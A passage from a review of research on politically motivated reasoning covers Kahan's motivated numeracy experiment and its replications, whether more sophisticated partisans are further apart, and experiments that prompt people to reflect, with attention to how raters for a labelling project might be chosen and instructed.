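Stagnaro and colleagues count ten earlier tests by other teams, of which only one, by Nurse and Grant (2020), clearly succeeded. Nurse and Grant used data about climate change with an Australian sample and found more bias among the more numerate participants. This is evidence that the effect is not limited to American arguments about guns, although one success in ten attempts could easily occur by chance.

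Three of the ten had mixed results. One was *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, who had fixed their analysis in advance. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a critique of Kahan's proposed mechanism, instead lists it among the studies that did not find the effect. Another mixed result came from Strömbäck and colleagues.

The third was by Guay and Johnston (2022), who tested whether conservatives are more prone to motivated reasoning than liberals and found little evidence that they are. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, re-analysed the data, which came from a table with Kahan's four numbers. Guay and Johnston had defined a welcome answer in three ways: by the participant's position on the issue, by ideology and by party.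 The advantage of a welcome answer grew with numeracy when it was defined by ideology (a coefficient of 0.31 on the product term) or party (0.34), and both results were statistically significant. When it was defined by the participant's position on the issue, the coefficient was 0.05 and not significant.

Kahan could reasonably claim this as partial support, because his theory concerns group loyalty, and party measures that more directly than an opinion about the minimum wage does. But the three analyses use the same survey, so they are not independent evidence. The analysis by position also had the most participants (1,435, compared with 956 for ideology and 1,198 for party).

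The remaining six tests did not find amplification. They include Ballarini and Sloman's test and *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), which studied 746 Western Europeans. Baker and colleagues (2020) gave 1,202 Mechanical Turk workers six problems each, on subjects that included gun control, welfare, Obamacare and climate change. Participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Numeracy raised accuracy on every type of problem without changing the size of this bias, and the bias was about as large on easy problems as on difficult ones.

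Baker's tables had a flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. Comparing the two numbers in the top row always gave the correct answer, so the study did not recreate the misleading shortcut that makes selective calculation useful. This makes the remaining bias more informative, because a participant who took the shortcut would have reached the right answer even when it was unwelcome. Stopping too early therefore cannot explain why people made more mistakes on problems with unwelcome answers. Some of them may have rejected what the numbers showed, or answered according to what they already believed.

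Lind and colleagues (2022) asked 1,015 participants to interpret figures about the effects of taking in refugees. Participants were right 69% of the time when the correct answer matched their beliefs and 51% of the time when it did not, but more numerate participants were no more biased than others. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2023), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, asked partisans to interpret data on mask mandates and tested the effect of paying them for accuracy. An earlier experiment by other researchers had announced payment after people saw the figures, when it could mainly change which answer they were willing to report. Chung and colleagues announced it beforehand, so it could also change how people worked through the data. Stagnaro and colleagues class this study, too, as a failure to replicate Kahan's finding.

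In the last of the six, Maguire, Persson, Västfjäll and Tinghög (2022) found no politically motivated reasoning when people interpreted figures about COVID-19 policies, so even the basic bias does not appear on every divisive subject.

The most recent test also failed to replicate the numeracy effect, but it is weak evidence. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 974 and 1,004 people in the United Kingdom. The political table showed whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that made it easier to open Muslim prayer rooms. The main analyses included only people with especially high or low scores on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, 323 in one experiment and 317 in the other. High and low scorers both read the table in line with their views. Numeracy did not increase this bias in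 the first experiment, where the researchers tested for it. However, only 165 people in that analysis had read the prayer room table, and the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect the bias itself, not an increase with numeracy. The study could easily have missed a moderate increase.

### A large sample of Americans

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to answer Kahan and Peters's objection. They recruited 2,355 people through AmeriSpeak, a panel based on a probability sample, which selects households at random instead of relying on volunteers. Before running the study, they registered their plans and confirmed with a co-author of the original experiment that the panel was representative enough to satisfy the objection.

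Each participant answered nine numeracy questions and interpreted one table with Kahan's four numbers. The table was about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. Because nobody saw a skin cream table, the study had about four times as many answers to political questions as the original.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer was concordant with their political identity. More numerate participants were also more accurate, by about 11 percentage points for each step up in numeracy, and the estimates were nearly identical for concordant and discordant answers (0.111 and 0.110). The coefficient on the product of concordance and numeracy was 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.94).

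Kahan's 20 extra points came from comparing people who had solved seven numeracy problems with people who had solved three, a gap of slightly less than two standard deviations, so the original effect was roughly 10 points per standard deviation. If Stagnaro and colleagues also measured numeracy in standard deviations, which the size of their coefficients suggests, they found about a fiftieth of that effect in a much larger sample, so a lack of statistical power can't explain the difference.

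On gun control alone, the result ran opposite to Kahan's, which counts against an objection the theory's supporters might raise, that gun control is special and averaging it with other topics hides the effect. A concordant answer raised accuracy by 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and by 2 points among those above it. The science comprehension thesis predicts this pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), and only about 470 people saw the gun table, slightly fewer than in Kahan's experiment. Only taxation showed a pattern resembling Kahan's, and that was not significant either (p = 0.069). With five topics and samples of this size, the estimates would probably fall on both sides of zero even if numeracy had no effect on the bias.

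Two differences from the original remain. Stagnaro and colleagues collected their data in January 2022, almost nine years after Kahan did, and public attitudes to these issues may have changed in that time. They also framed the gun control question around gun deaths instead of crime. Neither difference clearly explains why numeracy would have stopped mattering, but the study does not prove that the 2013 result was a fluke. It does show that the effect is not a general feature of how Americans read political data.

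### The bias that remains

The table sets out the samples and verdicts. "Bias" means that people were more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics or beliefs.

| Study | Sample | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 US adults | Bias and amplification |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 66 students, about one of them conservative | Bias, no amplification; too small to test it |
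| Nurse and Grant | Australian sample | Amplification |
| Baker and colleagues | 1,202 Mechanical Turk workers | Bias, no amplification |
| Persson and colleagues | Preregistered, with high statistical power | Bias; mixed or no amplification, depending on who classifies it |
| Guay and Johnston | 956 to 1,435 people, depending on the analysis | Bias; amplification by ideology and party but not by issue position |
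| Lind and colleagues | 1,015 people | Bias, no amplification |
| Maguire and colleagues | People reading COVID-19 figures | No bias |
| Chung and colleagues | Partisans reading mask-mandate figures | No amplification |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 US adults from a probability sample | Bias of 9.3 points, no amplification |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | 974 and 1,004 UK adults (323 and 317 in the main analyses) | Bias, no amplification; weak test of it |

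Both the number of studies on each side and the quality of the evidence weigh against the theory, although counting studies is crude because it gives the 66 students as much weight as the 2,355 adults. The largest and most representative test found practically no amplification, and the studies that give the theory some support are mixed or isolated. I therefore expect greater numeracy to improve accuracy in both parties and leave the partisan gap on a political table about the same.

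The bias itself is harder to dismiss, and several processes could produce it. A comment under *Failure of failure to replicate* describes one in which people may need less certainty before choosing an answer they like, however well they understand the numbers. This would affect strong and weak reasoners by roughly similar amounts, which is close to what Stagnaro and colleagues found. Prior beliefs are another possible cause, but controlling for them reduced the 9.3-point advantage only to 8.1.

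Gustafsson and colleagues also tested two ways of reducing the bias. They showed participants the same problem twice and added help the second time. In one experiment, they added a text that worked through the calculation. This improved accuracy but reduced the bias only slightly, perhaps because many people did not read the text closely. In the other experiment, they added percentages to the table next to the counts. Without the percentages, participants with strongly authoritarian views were right 64% of the time when the correct answer was that extremism had risen, and 31% when it had fallen. With the percentages, they were right 64% and 62% of the time. Among participants at the other end of the scale, the gap fell from 19 points to 13.

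No group saw the problem twice without help, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Even so, in one experiment people whose politics had made them misread a table mostly read it correctly once someone had done the arithmetic for them, whereas in the other an explanation of how to do it left most of the bias in place. A labelling project that asks whether a gun law is justified could therefore show raters the relevant rates instead of raw counts, though this would help only with the factual part of the verdict.

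## Are more reflective partisans further apart?

Kahan's table problem tests how people interpret figures they have just seen, whereas surveys ask what people already believe. Researchers use the survey answers to check whether the two political sides differ more among people who score high on tests of knowledge or reasoning. The best-known surveys found that they do, and much of the idea that sophistication divides people comes from these surveys. The pattern is fairly solid for climate change, but it holds on only a minority of the issues tested. Researchers also seriously dispute whether it is evidence of motivated reasoning at all.

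### Climate change and the funnel

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 American adults how serious a risk climate change poses, and tested their numeracy and knowledge of basic science. Those with the best scores worried very slightly less, whereas the science comprehension thesis predicts that they would worry most. Kahan's research group reported in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* that the correlation was 0.09, and that less concerned people answered 12.6 of 22 questions correctly, compared with 12.3 for more concerned people.

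This average combines two opposite trends. Concern rose with test scores among people who favour equality and communal responsibility, but fell among people who favour hierarchy and individual responsibility. The two groups were therefore furthest apart among the highest scorers. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, a study of views on immigration, calls this shape a funnel because the gap between left and right widens as education rises.

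Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) looked for the same pattern on six issues in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. People with more education and science literacy were more divided along political or religious lines on climate change, stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution. The study found little polarization over nanotechnology or genetically modified food.

Educated people can be better informed and still be more politically divided. According to *Understanding factual belief polarization*, highly educated citizens are less likely than others to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, even though ideology and climate beliefs are most closely linked in this group. Well-informed government officials also hold more accurate beliefs than ordinary citizens, but on some issues their beliefs are more closely tied to their party.

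These surveys measured knowledge and education more than the habit of reflection. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 1,750 American adults. Conservatives did no better or worse on it than liberals. After the test, Kahan told some participants that people who accept climate change tend to score higher, and told others that people who reject it do. Everyone rated how well the test measures whether a person is reflective and open-minded. Participants rated the test more highly when told that their own side scored higher, and the highest scorers showed this bias most strongly. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan says such experiments caught people "in the act" of using their reasoning skill to protect their identity.

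### Seventeen issues instead of a few

Climate change and evolution are unusually divisive, so they may be a poor guide to other issues. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) about 17 claims that other Americans had judged politically divisive in a pilot study. The claims covered subjects such as nuclear power, vaccines, homeopathy and the heritability of IQ. The researchers combined three measures of cognitive sophistication: the Cognitive Reflection Test, a scale of openness to contrary evidence, and a test of how profound people find randomly generated nonsense.

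Most of the issues were much less partisan than the pilot participants had assumed. Only two, global warming and whether biological sex can be ambiguous, showed a correlation above 0.2 between belief and party or ideology in both samples.

On 12 of the 17 issues, the relationship between sophistication and belief differed significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The partisan gap widens only if the party that already leans further towards the scientific position also shows the larger increase in agreement with it as sophistication rises. The published correlations fit this pattern in both samples on five issues, the first five in the table. On the other seven, the pattern appeared in only one sample or the parties barely differed to begin with.

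| Issue | Party closer to the scientific position | Sophistication and pro-science belief, Democrats | Same, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | Democrats | 0.30 and 0.40 | −0.04 and −0.16 |
| Evolution | Democrats | 0.14 and 0.27 | 0.01 and −0.15 |
| Big Bang | Democrats | 0.20 and 0.21 | 0.02 and −0.21 |
| Ambiguity of biological sex | Democrats | 0.37 and 0.29 | −0.02 and 0.04 |
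| Sexism and the wage gap | Republicans | 0.00 and 0.02 | 0.22 and 0.32 |
| Vaccines | Democrats, slightly | 0.37 and 0.46 | 0.31 and 0.48 |
| Genetically modified food | Neither | 0.35 and 0.31 | 0.23 and 0.33 |

Each cell gives the correlation in the first sample and then in the second. Vaccines and modified food show the more common result, in which better reasoners in both parties are closer to the scientific position. Of the 68 correlations, counting each party in each sample separately, 40 linked greater sophistication with pro-science belief, 6 linked it with anti-science belief, and 22 were not significant.

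Pennycook and colleagues argue that if people use their reasoning to defend their group, sophistication should move the two parties in opposite directions, which is a stricter test than whether the gap between them widens. They found this pattern on three issues in the second sample (global warming, evolution and the Big Bang) and on none in the first.

The strict test may be too demanding. If good reasoning draws everyone towards the scientific view but loyalty pulls one party back, agreement with that view could stay flat in that party as sophistication increases and rise in the other, as in the first sample's figures on global warming. Pennycook and colleagues accept that this pattern fits a weaker form of politically motivated reasoning. The most sophisticated partisans would also still be furthest apart, which is what matters to someone choosing raters.

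One caveat to the three reversals is that nearly half of the second sample failed at least one attention check, and the researchers kept these people in the analysis. Careless respondents tend to score low on reasoning tests and to give answers that don't reflect their politics, so including them can make low scorers look less partisan than they are. However, the correlations were very similar among those who passed the checks.

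#### Asking people to be partisan

Pennycook and colleagues then tested whether partisan motives have more effect on better reasoners. In two experiments, with 808 and 911 people in the analysis, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 with six arguments about climate change, three supporting the view that humans are causing harmful warming and three opposing it. The researchers told half of the participants to "view the information through a political lens".

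The results without the instruction show the clearest amplification in this literature. In the fitted model for the second experiment, people who solved none of the reflection problems agreed with concordant arguments about 6 points more than with discordant ones, while people who solved all of them agreed about 38 points more.

The political-lens instruction made weak reasoners more partisan and strong reasoners less so. Under that instruction, the model's estimate of the partisan gap is about 16 points for people who solved no problems and 21 for those who solved them all. The first experiment showed the same tendency, but it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.082). If sophistication helps people serve partisan motives, the political lens should instead have widened the gap most among the best reasoners.

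The researchers wondered whether able participants took the original instruction as a warning against partisanship, so they removed a sentence about the "political divide" before the second experiment. The reversal became stronger. Even so, asking people to think politically may not produce the loyalty they feel in an argument with friends, and it may have led some participants to notice and correct a bias. The experiments therefore cast doubt on partisan motives as the cause of the 38-point gap, but they don't establish its cause.

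### Tests in other countries and on other beliefs

A study outside the United States found a large partisan bias that barely changed with reflection. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023) asked 1,353 Argentinians whether 30 statements by politicians were true. A fact-checking organisation had found half of them true and half false. The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. They had decided to call an effect reliable only if their model gave it a probability above 95%.

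The analysis used signal detection theory, which measures how well people distinguish true from false statements separately from how inclined they are to answer "true" whatever the facts. A simple accuracy score mixes the two. Partisan bias is the increase in the inclination to answer "true" when a statement suits the person's side. This increase was 0.663 on the model's scale for each standard deviation of concordance.

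Argentinian partisans who scored one standard deviation higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test had a bias that was larger by 0.016. The probability that this difference was above zero was 92%, just short of the threshold. Any amplification was slight, since 0.016 is about 2% of the bias itself and even the top of the 95% interval (0.037) is less than 6%.

The study has weaknesses. The researchers mistakenly used the three-item version of the test instead of the planned six-item version. The volunteers' average age was 58, and the researchers recruited some of them through the comment sections of news sites.

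Maglić, Pavlović and Franc (2021), in *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis*, surveyed 12,490 people in 17 countries about distancing, hygiene and support for restrictions during the pandemic. They found no strong evidence that political orientation changed how analytic thinking related to any of these. Political division over the measures was also small overall, so there was little gap for analytic thinking to widen.

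How much people value rationality may also matter. Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, gave Pennycook's 17 items to samples of 470 and 512 people and measured how much they valued basing beliefs on logic and evidence. In the first study, conservatives who scored higher on analytic thinking were less likely to accept claims such as evolution and global warming if they cared little about logic and evidence, but more likely to accept them if they cared a lot. Among liberals, how much they valued rationality made no such difference.

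This would explain why the same ability sometimes widens the gap and sometimes narrows it. But the difference between liberals and conservatives came from a follow-up analysis. The broader finding it builds on, that analytic thinking predicts science beliefs more strongly among people who value rationality, did not replicate in the second study, though it was significant when the researchers pooled both samples.

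### How two honest readers can look partisan

Even where the gap widens, motivated reasoning may not be the cause. The main objection, which Tappin, Pennycook and Rand make in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, is that different prior beliefs can produce the same pattern.

Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that requiring a permit to buy a handgun reduces deaths, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. Neither wants a particular answer to be true. Both then read a study reporting that a permit law reduced deaths. They agree that about half of such studies are sound, and that a sound study reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time.

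Ana expects a sound study to report a reduction 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Ben expects it 26% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). Both expect a flawed study to report one 50% of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives the chance that this study is sound:

Ana: (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 60%

Ben: (0.5 × 0.26) / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 34%

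Ana and Ben both reasoned perfectly from what they believed. But if a researcher asked how convincing the study was, their answers would differ by about 25 points, and each would seem to have judged it by whether they liked its conclusion. Both also became more confident that the law works, Ana going from 80% to 90% and Ben from 20% to 37%, so the study brought them slightly closer together.

In Yilmaz and Ståhl's summary of the argument, cognitive sophistication matters because analytic partisans probably have more developed prior beliefs, which differ more between the parties. Suppose that Cara and Dev have thought less about guns, and start at 60% and 40%. The same arithmetic gives them a 54% and a 46% chance that the study is sound, a difference of 8 points. The researcher would find a gap three times as wide between the more reflective pair and might conclude that reflection had strengthened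 their partisan motives, even though nobody in the example has any.

The objection also applies to Kahan's experiment on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Someone convinced that the evidence for climate change is overwhelming would expect reflective people to accept it. If they learn that people who reject climate change do better on a test of reflection, they have some reason to doubt the test.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand ran three studies in which they measured people's prior beliefs and adjusted for them. After this adjustment, political identity still affected how people judged evidence, but the effect was no stronger among more sophisticated people. Sophistication did fairly consistently strengthen the effect of prior beliefs. This suggests that better reasoners apply their existing beliefs more thoroughly, which can polarize their judgments even without group loyalty.

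This doesn't rule out that motivated reasoning shaped the prior beliefs. Ben may think permits are useless because he has read good research, or because he spent ten years dismissing studies he disliked. In the second case, statistically adjusting for his prior belief would remove some of the motivated reasoning that the researchers wanted to find.

### A test in which prior beliefs cannot matter

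One way around the problem is to give people information that their prior beliefs cannot help them judge. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2022) does this in two steps. Participants first answered a factual question with a number, such as how many murders and manslaughters there were per million Americans in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. Thaler asked for the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, and paid them according to how accurate they were.

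Participants then read a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which source it was and had to estimate the probability that it was True News.

Suppose a Republican guesses 60 because she believes that crime got worse under Obama. Her guess already reflects that belief. She thinks the answer is as likely to be above 60 as below it, so from her point of view True News and Fake News are equally likely to tell her "higher", and the message gives her no information about its source. If she still finds "higher" more believable than "lower", her prior belief about crime cannot explain the difference, but a wish to believe that crime rose could.

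The experiment ran on Mechanical Turk in 2018, and the main analysis covered 897 people who preferred one party to the other. They rated messages that suited their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The bias was significant on eight of nine political topics, including immigration, racial discrimination and gun laws, and stronger partisans were more biased. People trusted welcome messages more than messages on neutral subjects, and unwelcome messages less. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with a new sample and got the same main results.

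Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News on the political topics, by 6 points, even though Fake News messages always pointed them further from the correct answer. Thaler's explanation is that people's wishes had already biased their guesses in one direction, so they were more inclined to trust messages that pushed them further the same way. If he is right, some of the prior beliefs that Tappin, Pennycook and Rand adjust for result from motivated reasoning.

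An alternative explanation is that participants may have made hasty first guesses, and the second screen prompted them to reflect and settle on something closer to their party's view. Thaler considers this unlikely, partly because people spent no longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), but he cannot rule it out.

Politically motivated reasoning therefore seems to be real but moderate in size, and it did not grow noticeably with education. After controlling for partisanship, Thaler found that the bias differed by no more than three percentage points between more and less educated people, or between any of the other demographic groups he compared. Education is an imperfect proxy for cognitive sophistication, which the experiment did not measure.

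### Own-side bias and intelligence

Research on intelligence has produced similar findings. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed studies of "myside bias", the tendency to evaluate evidence, produce arguments and test ideas in favour of one's own opinions. Studies using many different measures had repeatedly found almost no relationship between this bias and intelligence. In an earlier experiment by Stanovich and West, American students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from US roads than to accept a German ban on an equally dangerous American car. Students with high scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, were just as biased as the rest.

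Some of this bias may come from prior opinions, so it doesn't measure motivated reasoning alone. But whatever the cause, the lack of a relationship between cleverness and bias is useful for a project choosing raters. It suggests that clever raters will favour their own side about as much as other raters do. This agrees with the largest replication of the table experiment, in which partisan bias did not change with numeracy.

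If ability doesn't increase the bias, something else must produce the funnel on climate change, possibly attention to politics. People who follow politics closely are more likely to know what their party thinks about global warming, and they tend to be more educated. Pennycook and colleagues did not measure political engagement, and they acknowledge that models of public opinion predict the strongest motivated reasoning among people who pay the most attention to politics.

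Stagnaro and Amsalem reported in 2025 that factual knowledge can reduce polarization. They randomly assigned people to read either a large set of facts about gun control, some supporting each side, or material with no political content, and the facts made attitudes more moderate. A correlation between knowledge and polarization can't establish that knowledge divides people, because people choose what they learn, and partisans may choose facts that suit them.

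People also differ in how well they judge their own reading of evidence. *Contested science* measured how people's beliefs changed after they saw evidence on climate change and nanotechnology. Only 11.9% became more extreme in the direction they already leaned on climate change, and 8.8% on nanotechnology. People with more insight into how well they had interpreted the evidence were less likely to do so. This insight is different from scoring well on a reasoning test, so a project that screens raters with the Cognitive Reflection Test would not measure it.

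## Experiments that make people reflect more

Surveys of reflective partisans cannot show what would happen if an average partisan thought for longer. Experiments that randomly assign people to reflect more or less, or in different ways, are the closest available test of what happens when raters are told to think before they label.

Many of these experiments measure extremity rather than the partisan gap. On a seven-point scale from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour", extremity is the distance from the midpoint, so an answer of 4 scores 0 and an answer of 1 or 7 scores 3. Extremity can rise without the parties moving apart. If Democrats and Republicans are each evenly split on an issue and everyone comes to hold their view more strongly, extremity goes up but the partisan gap stays at zero.

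### Thinking alone about one thing

In 1978, the psychologist Abraham Tesser reviewed experiments in which people's attitudes became more extreme after they had thought about something for a while without learning anything new. *Thought and number of cognitions as determinants of attitude change* (Tesser and Cowan, 1975) describes the basic comparison, in which some participants think about a person or thing while others do a distracting task, and those who think end up with more extreme attitudes.

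Tesser proposed that thinking about something makes a person's beliefs about it more consistent with their overall feeling toward it. If a new colleague strikes you as slightly arrogant and you spend five minutes thinking about her, you may reinterpret her silence at lunch as contempt and forget that she held the door. In an early experiment by Sadler and Tesser (1973), participants listed their thoughts about a partner who was either likeable or not. Those who had been free to think listed more thoughts that matched their attitude than those who had been distracted, but about the same number that didn't match.

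Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that a simpler process might also contribute to polarization, in which repeatedly expressing an evaluation, even silently, makes it more extreme. They cited Tesser's results as one reason to think so. On either account, someone with a mild dislike and time to think could polarize without party loyalty or a wish to reach a particular conclusion.

Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, refer to repeated demonstrations of the effect and propose that it depends on both how many thoughts people produce and how they assess them. But the effect can be small. In Min's (2005) *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification*, thinking alone slightly polarized attitudes to alcohol and food, while analysing reasons slightly depolarized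 them.

Much of this research also doesn't deal directly with politics. Tesser and Cowan's 64 participants, for example, judged invented people described with four or eight adjectives. Lord and Rebollar (2022) studied a political issue, asking some participants to attribute personality traits to supporters and opponents of legal abortion while others listed synonyms for traits. Those who attributed traits liked people on their own side more and people on the other side less. This result is about feelings toward the two sides, so it doesn't show that anyone's moral judgment of abortion became more extreme.

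### Giving people more time

If people use reasoning to defend their party, hurried partisans should be less biased than partisans who have time to think, because they have less opportunity to rationalize.

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tested this with political news headlines and 1,635 Mechanical Turk workers. Some workers judged each headline under time pressure while holding something in memory, then judged it again without constraints. Others judged each headline once, without constraints.

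People believed false headlines less when they had time to think, and believed true headlines about as much as before. The political divide was the same in the hurried and unhurried answers, so reflection corrected some mistakes without making people noticeably more partisan. This is good evidence against the idea that reflection amplifies political bias on questions with a checkable answer, where people who stop to think can notice that a headline is implausible. It is weaker evidence about judgments that depend on values.

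Bago and colleagues' 2023 study of arguments about climate change used a similar constraint and also measured prior beliefs. When people had more time, their ratings of the arguments matched their prior beliefs more closely. Once the researchers took those beliefs into account, extra reasoning did not increase the influence of partisanship.

So the experiment does not support the claim that people use extra time to protect their party. However, a project that collects labels does not adjust them for prior beliefs, so the two parties' labels could still move further apart. For the factual part of a judgment, time to think can both remove careless errors and tie answers more closely to what people already believed. Which effect is larger presumably depends on how far those beliefs differ.

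### Explaining how a policy works

Researchers can also vary what people think about. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) suspected that people hold strong views on complicated policies partly because they overestimate how well they understand them. Earlier research had found that people think they know how everyday objects such as toilets and combination locks work until someone asks them to explain it.

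In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and a national flat tax. They then explained step by step how two of the policies work. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among the 87 participants who had also given their positions beforehand, the average extremity of those positions fell from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 3.

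People might moderate their position out of embarrassment after writing a poor explanation, so Fernbach and colleagues had the other 111 participants give their position only after explaining. Their positions were less extreme (1.19) than those the first group had reported before explaining anything (1.41).

The second experiment compared explaining with listing reasons. After excluding people who failed an attention check, it had 112 participants. The 47 who explained how the policies work became more moderate again. The 65 who listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate or more extreme overall, although extremity did rise among those whose "reason" was merely an evaluation of the policy. (This is roughly what Downing and colleagues would expect, since such people had only expressed their attitude once more.)

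Fernbach and colleagues think the two tasks differ because people can give reasons by citing a value, a general principle or hearsay, without knowing much, while explaining a mechanism exposes what they don't know. The evidence for this contrast was weak. They report the difference in extremity between the two tasks as significant at the 0.05 level, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.051.

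A third experiment, with 92 participants in the analysis, offered people a 20-cent bonus that they could donate to a group campaigning on the issue. Among participants who started with the strongest positions, those who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than those who had explained the policy.

#### The replications

The idea that asking people to explain policies reduces extremism has not held up well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported understanding the policies less after explaining them, but their positions did not become more moderate. None of the key effects was statistically significant.

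Crawford and Ruscio had 306 participants, fewer than they had planned. Only 1% failed the attention check, compared with 21% in the original experiment. They had written their own check because the original was no longer available, and theirs may have been too easy. They therefore repeated the experiment with 405 people and a harder check, which makes careless participants a less likely explanation for the failure to replicate.

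A further test gave the opposite result. In *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) found that people's positions were more extreme after they had put their understanding of a policy into words. FORRT's replication record, an online collection of attempts to repeat published studies, classes both this test and Crawford and Ruscio's as failed replications.

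In a follow-up to the original study, which Sloman also worked on, Sloman and Vives (2022) separated issues that people judge by consequences from issues that involve protected values, which people refuse to trade against other benefits. Explaining reduced both people's sense of understanding and the extremity of their views only on issues judged by consequences. If that is right, the method would help least with the questions where moral labels are most contentious. Someone who thinks abortion is killing can discover that they don't know how a clinic regulation works and still have no reason to soften their view of abortion.

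### Listing reasons for a position

Listing reasons is closer to what a rater would probably do if told to reflect, and the evidence on its effects conflicts. Fernbach and colleagues found no overall change in how extreme people's views were, but their group had only 65 people. Crawford and Ruscio found that people who justified a belief they already held came to hold it more strongly, reproducing what they describe as a well-established finding.

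The largest experiment on the subject did not find this effect. Blumenau, whose study of British political opinions was discussed earlier, recruited 3,010 people in January 2022 and another 1,438 in May and June. Each person gave a view on four issues from a set of six that included the top rate of income tax, the minimum wage, transgender rights and offensive speech. Half first had to "think very carefully" and write down as many reasons for their view as possible.

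Blumenau measured polarization as the average distance between each person's answer and the average answer, which captures disagreement more directly than extremity does. Writing reasons did not change average polarization across the six issues in either sample. The estimates were precise, and there were no larger effects in particular groups of voters. However, the experiment had only enough participants to detect large effects on a single issue, so it could have missed moderate ones.

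The result counts against two theories. If people form opinions by averaging the considerations that come to mind, bringing more to mind should make their opinions vary less. If they search only for reasons that support their first reaction, their opinions could become more extreme. Blumenau notes that the second theory is also compatible with no change, because people may become more confident without changing position.

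The order of the tasks may explain why these studies conflict. Participants in Fernbach's comparison and its replications stated a position, listed reasons, then stated their position again. Blumenau's participants wrote their reasons before they chose an answer. People who have already committed to a position may look for ways to defend it, as Stanley and colleagues suggested about their own experiments. This is a guess, because none of these researchers varied the order for people who listed reasons. The studies also differed in country, issue and response scale.

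The same prompt to reflect may affect people differently. In a 1987 American survey, the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman asked some respondents to stop and think about an issue before answering. According to Blumenau, this made opinions on different issues more consistent with each other only among politically sophisticated respondents. More consistent opinions would tend to match party positions more closely. But the survey had only 450 respondents and covered three issues, and the two groups chose from different response options, so the prompt may not be the only cause of differences between them.

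### Ten minutes of research

Connor and colleagues found that political bias among 746 Western Europeans did not grow with numeracy. They also wanted to know whether active reasoning, which here meant researching a subject critically, would reduce the bias.

Participants first spent about ten minutes researching either medical treatments or immigration policy, depending on which table they would read later. Half of them used a website called rbutr, which pairs articles with others that argue against them. The other half searched however they liked. A timer stopped them from moving on early. Participants then read a table with Kahan's numbers, about either a skin cream or a stricter entry policy meant to reduce radicalization among immigrants.

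People who used rbutr did no better than people who searched on their own. Across both groups, 43% answered correctly, close to the 41% in Kahan's experiment, where participants did no research. The political bias also remained. Participants with egalitarian or communitarian values were less likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the stricter policy worked.

The design can't show that reflection doesn't help, because every participant did some research and there was no group without it to compare them with. Comparing them with Kahan's American participants mixes the effect of the research with differences in country and topic. Some participants also reported that rbutr was hard to use or broke down. Connor and colleagues accept that they could not tell whether active reasoning had reduced the bias.

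They contrast their task with an experiment by Scherer and colleagues, in which highly numerate people did better on a probability problem when asked to give reasons for both the correct and the incorrect answer. Those participants reasoned about the problem while solving it. Participants in their own task spent ten minutes on general reading about immigration, which does not teach people to compare proportions in a table.

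### Seven minutes of writing

The most recent experiment most resembles a reflection step in a labelling task. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues recruited 1,173 Americans through Prolific. Participants read a short neutral briefing on one of three proposals: requiring people on Medicaid (public health insurance for those on low incomes) to work, letting police use live facial recognition in public, or ending federal funding for public broadcasters. They then said how much they agreed with the proposal.

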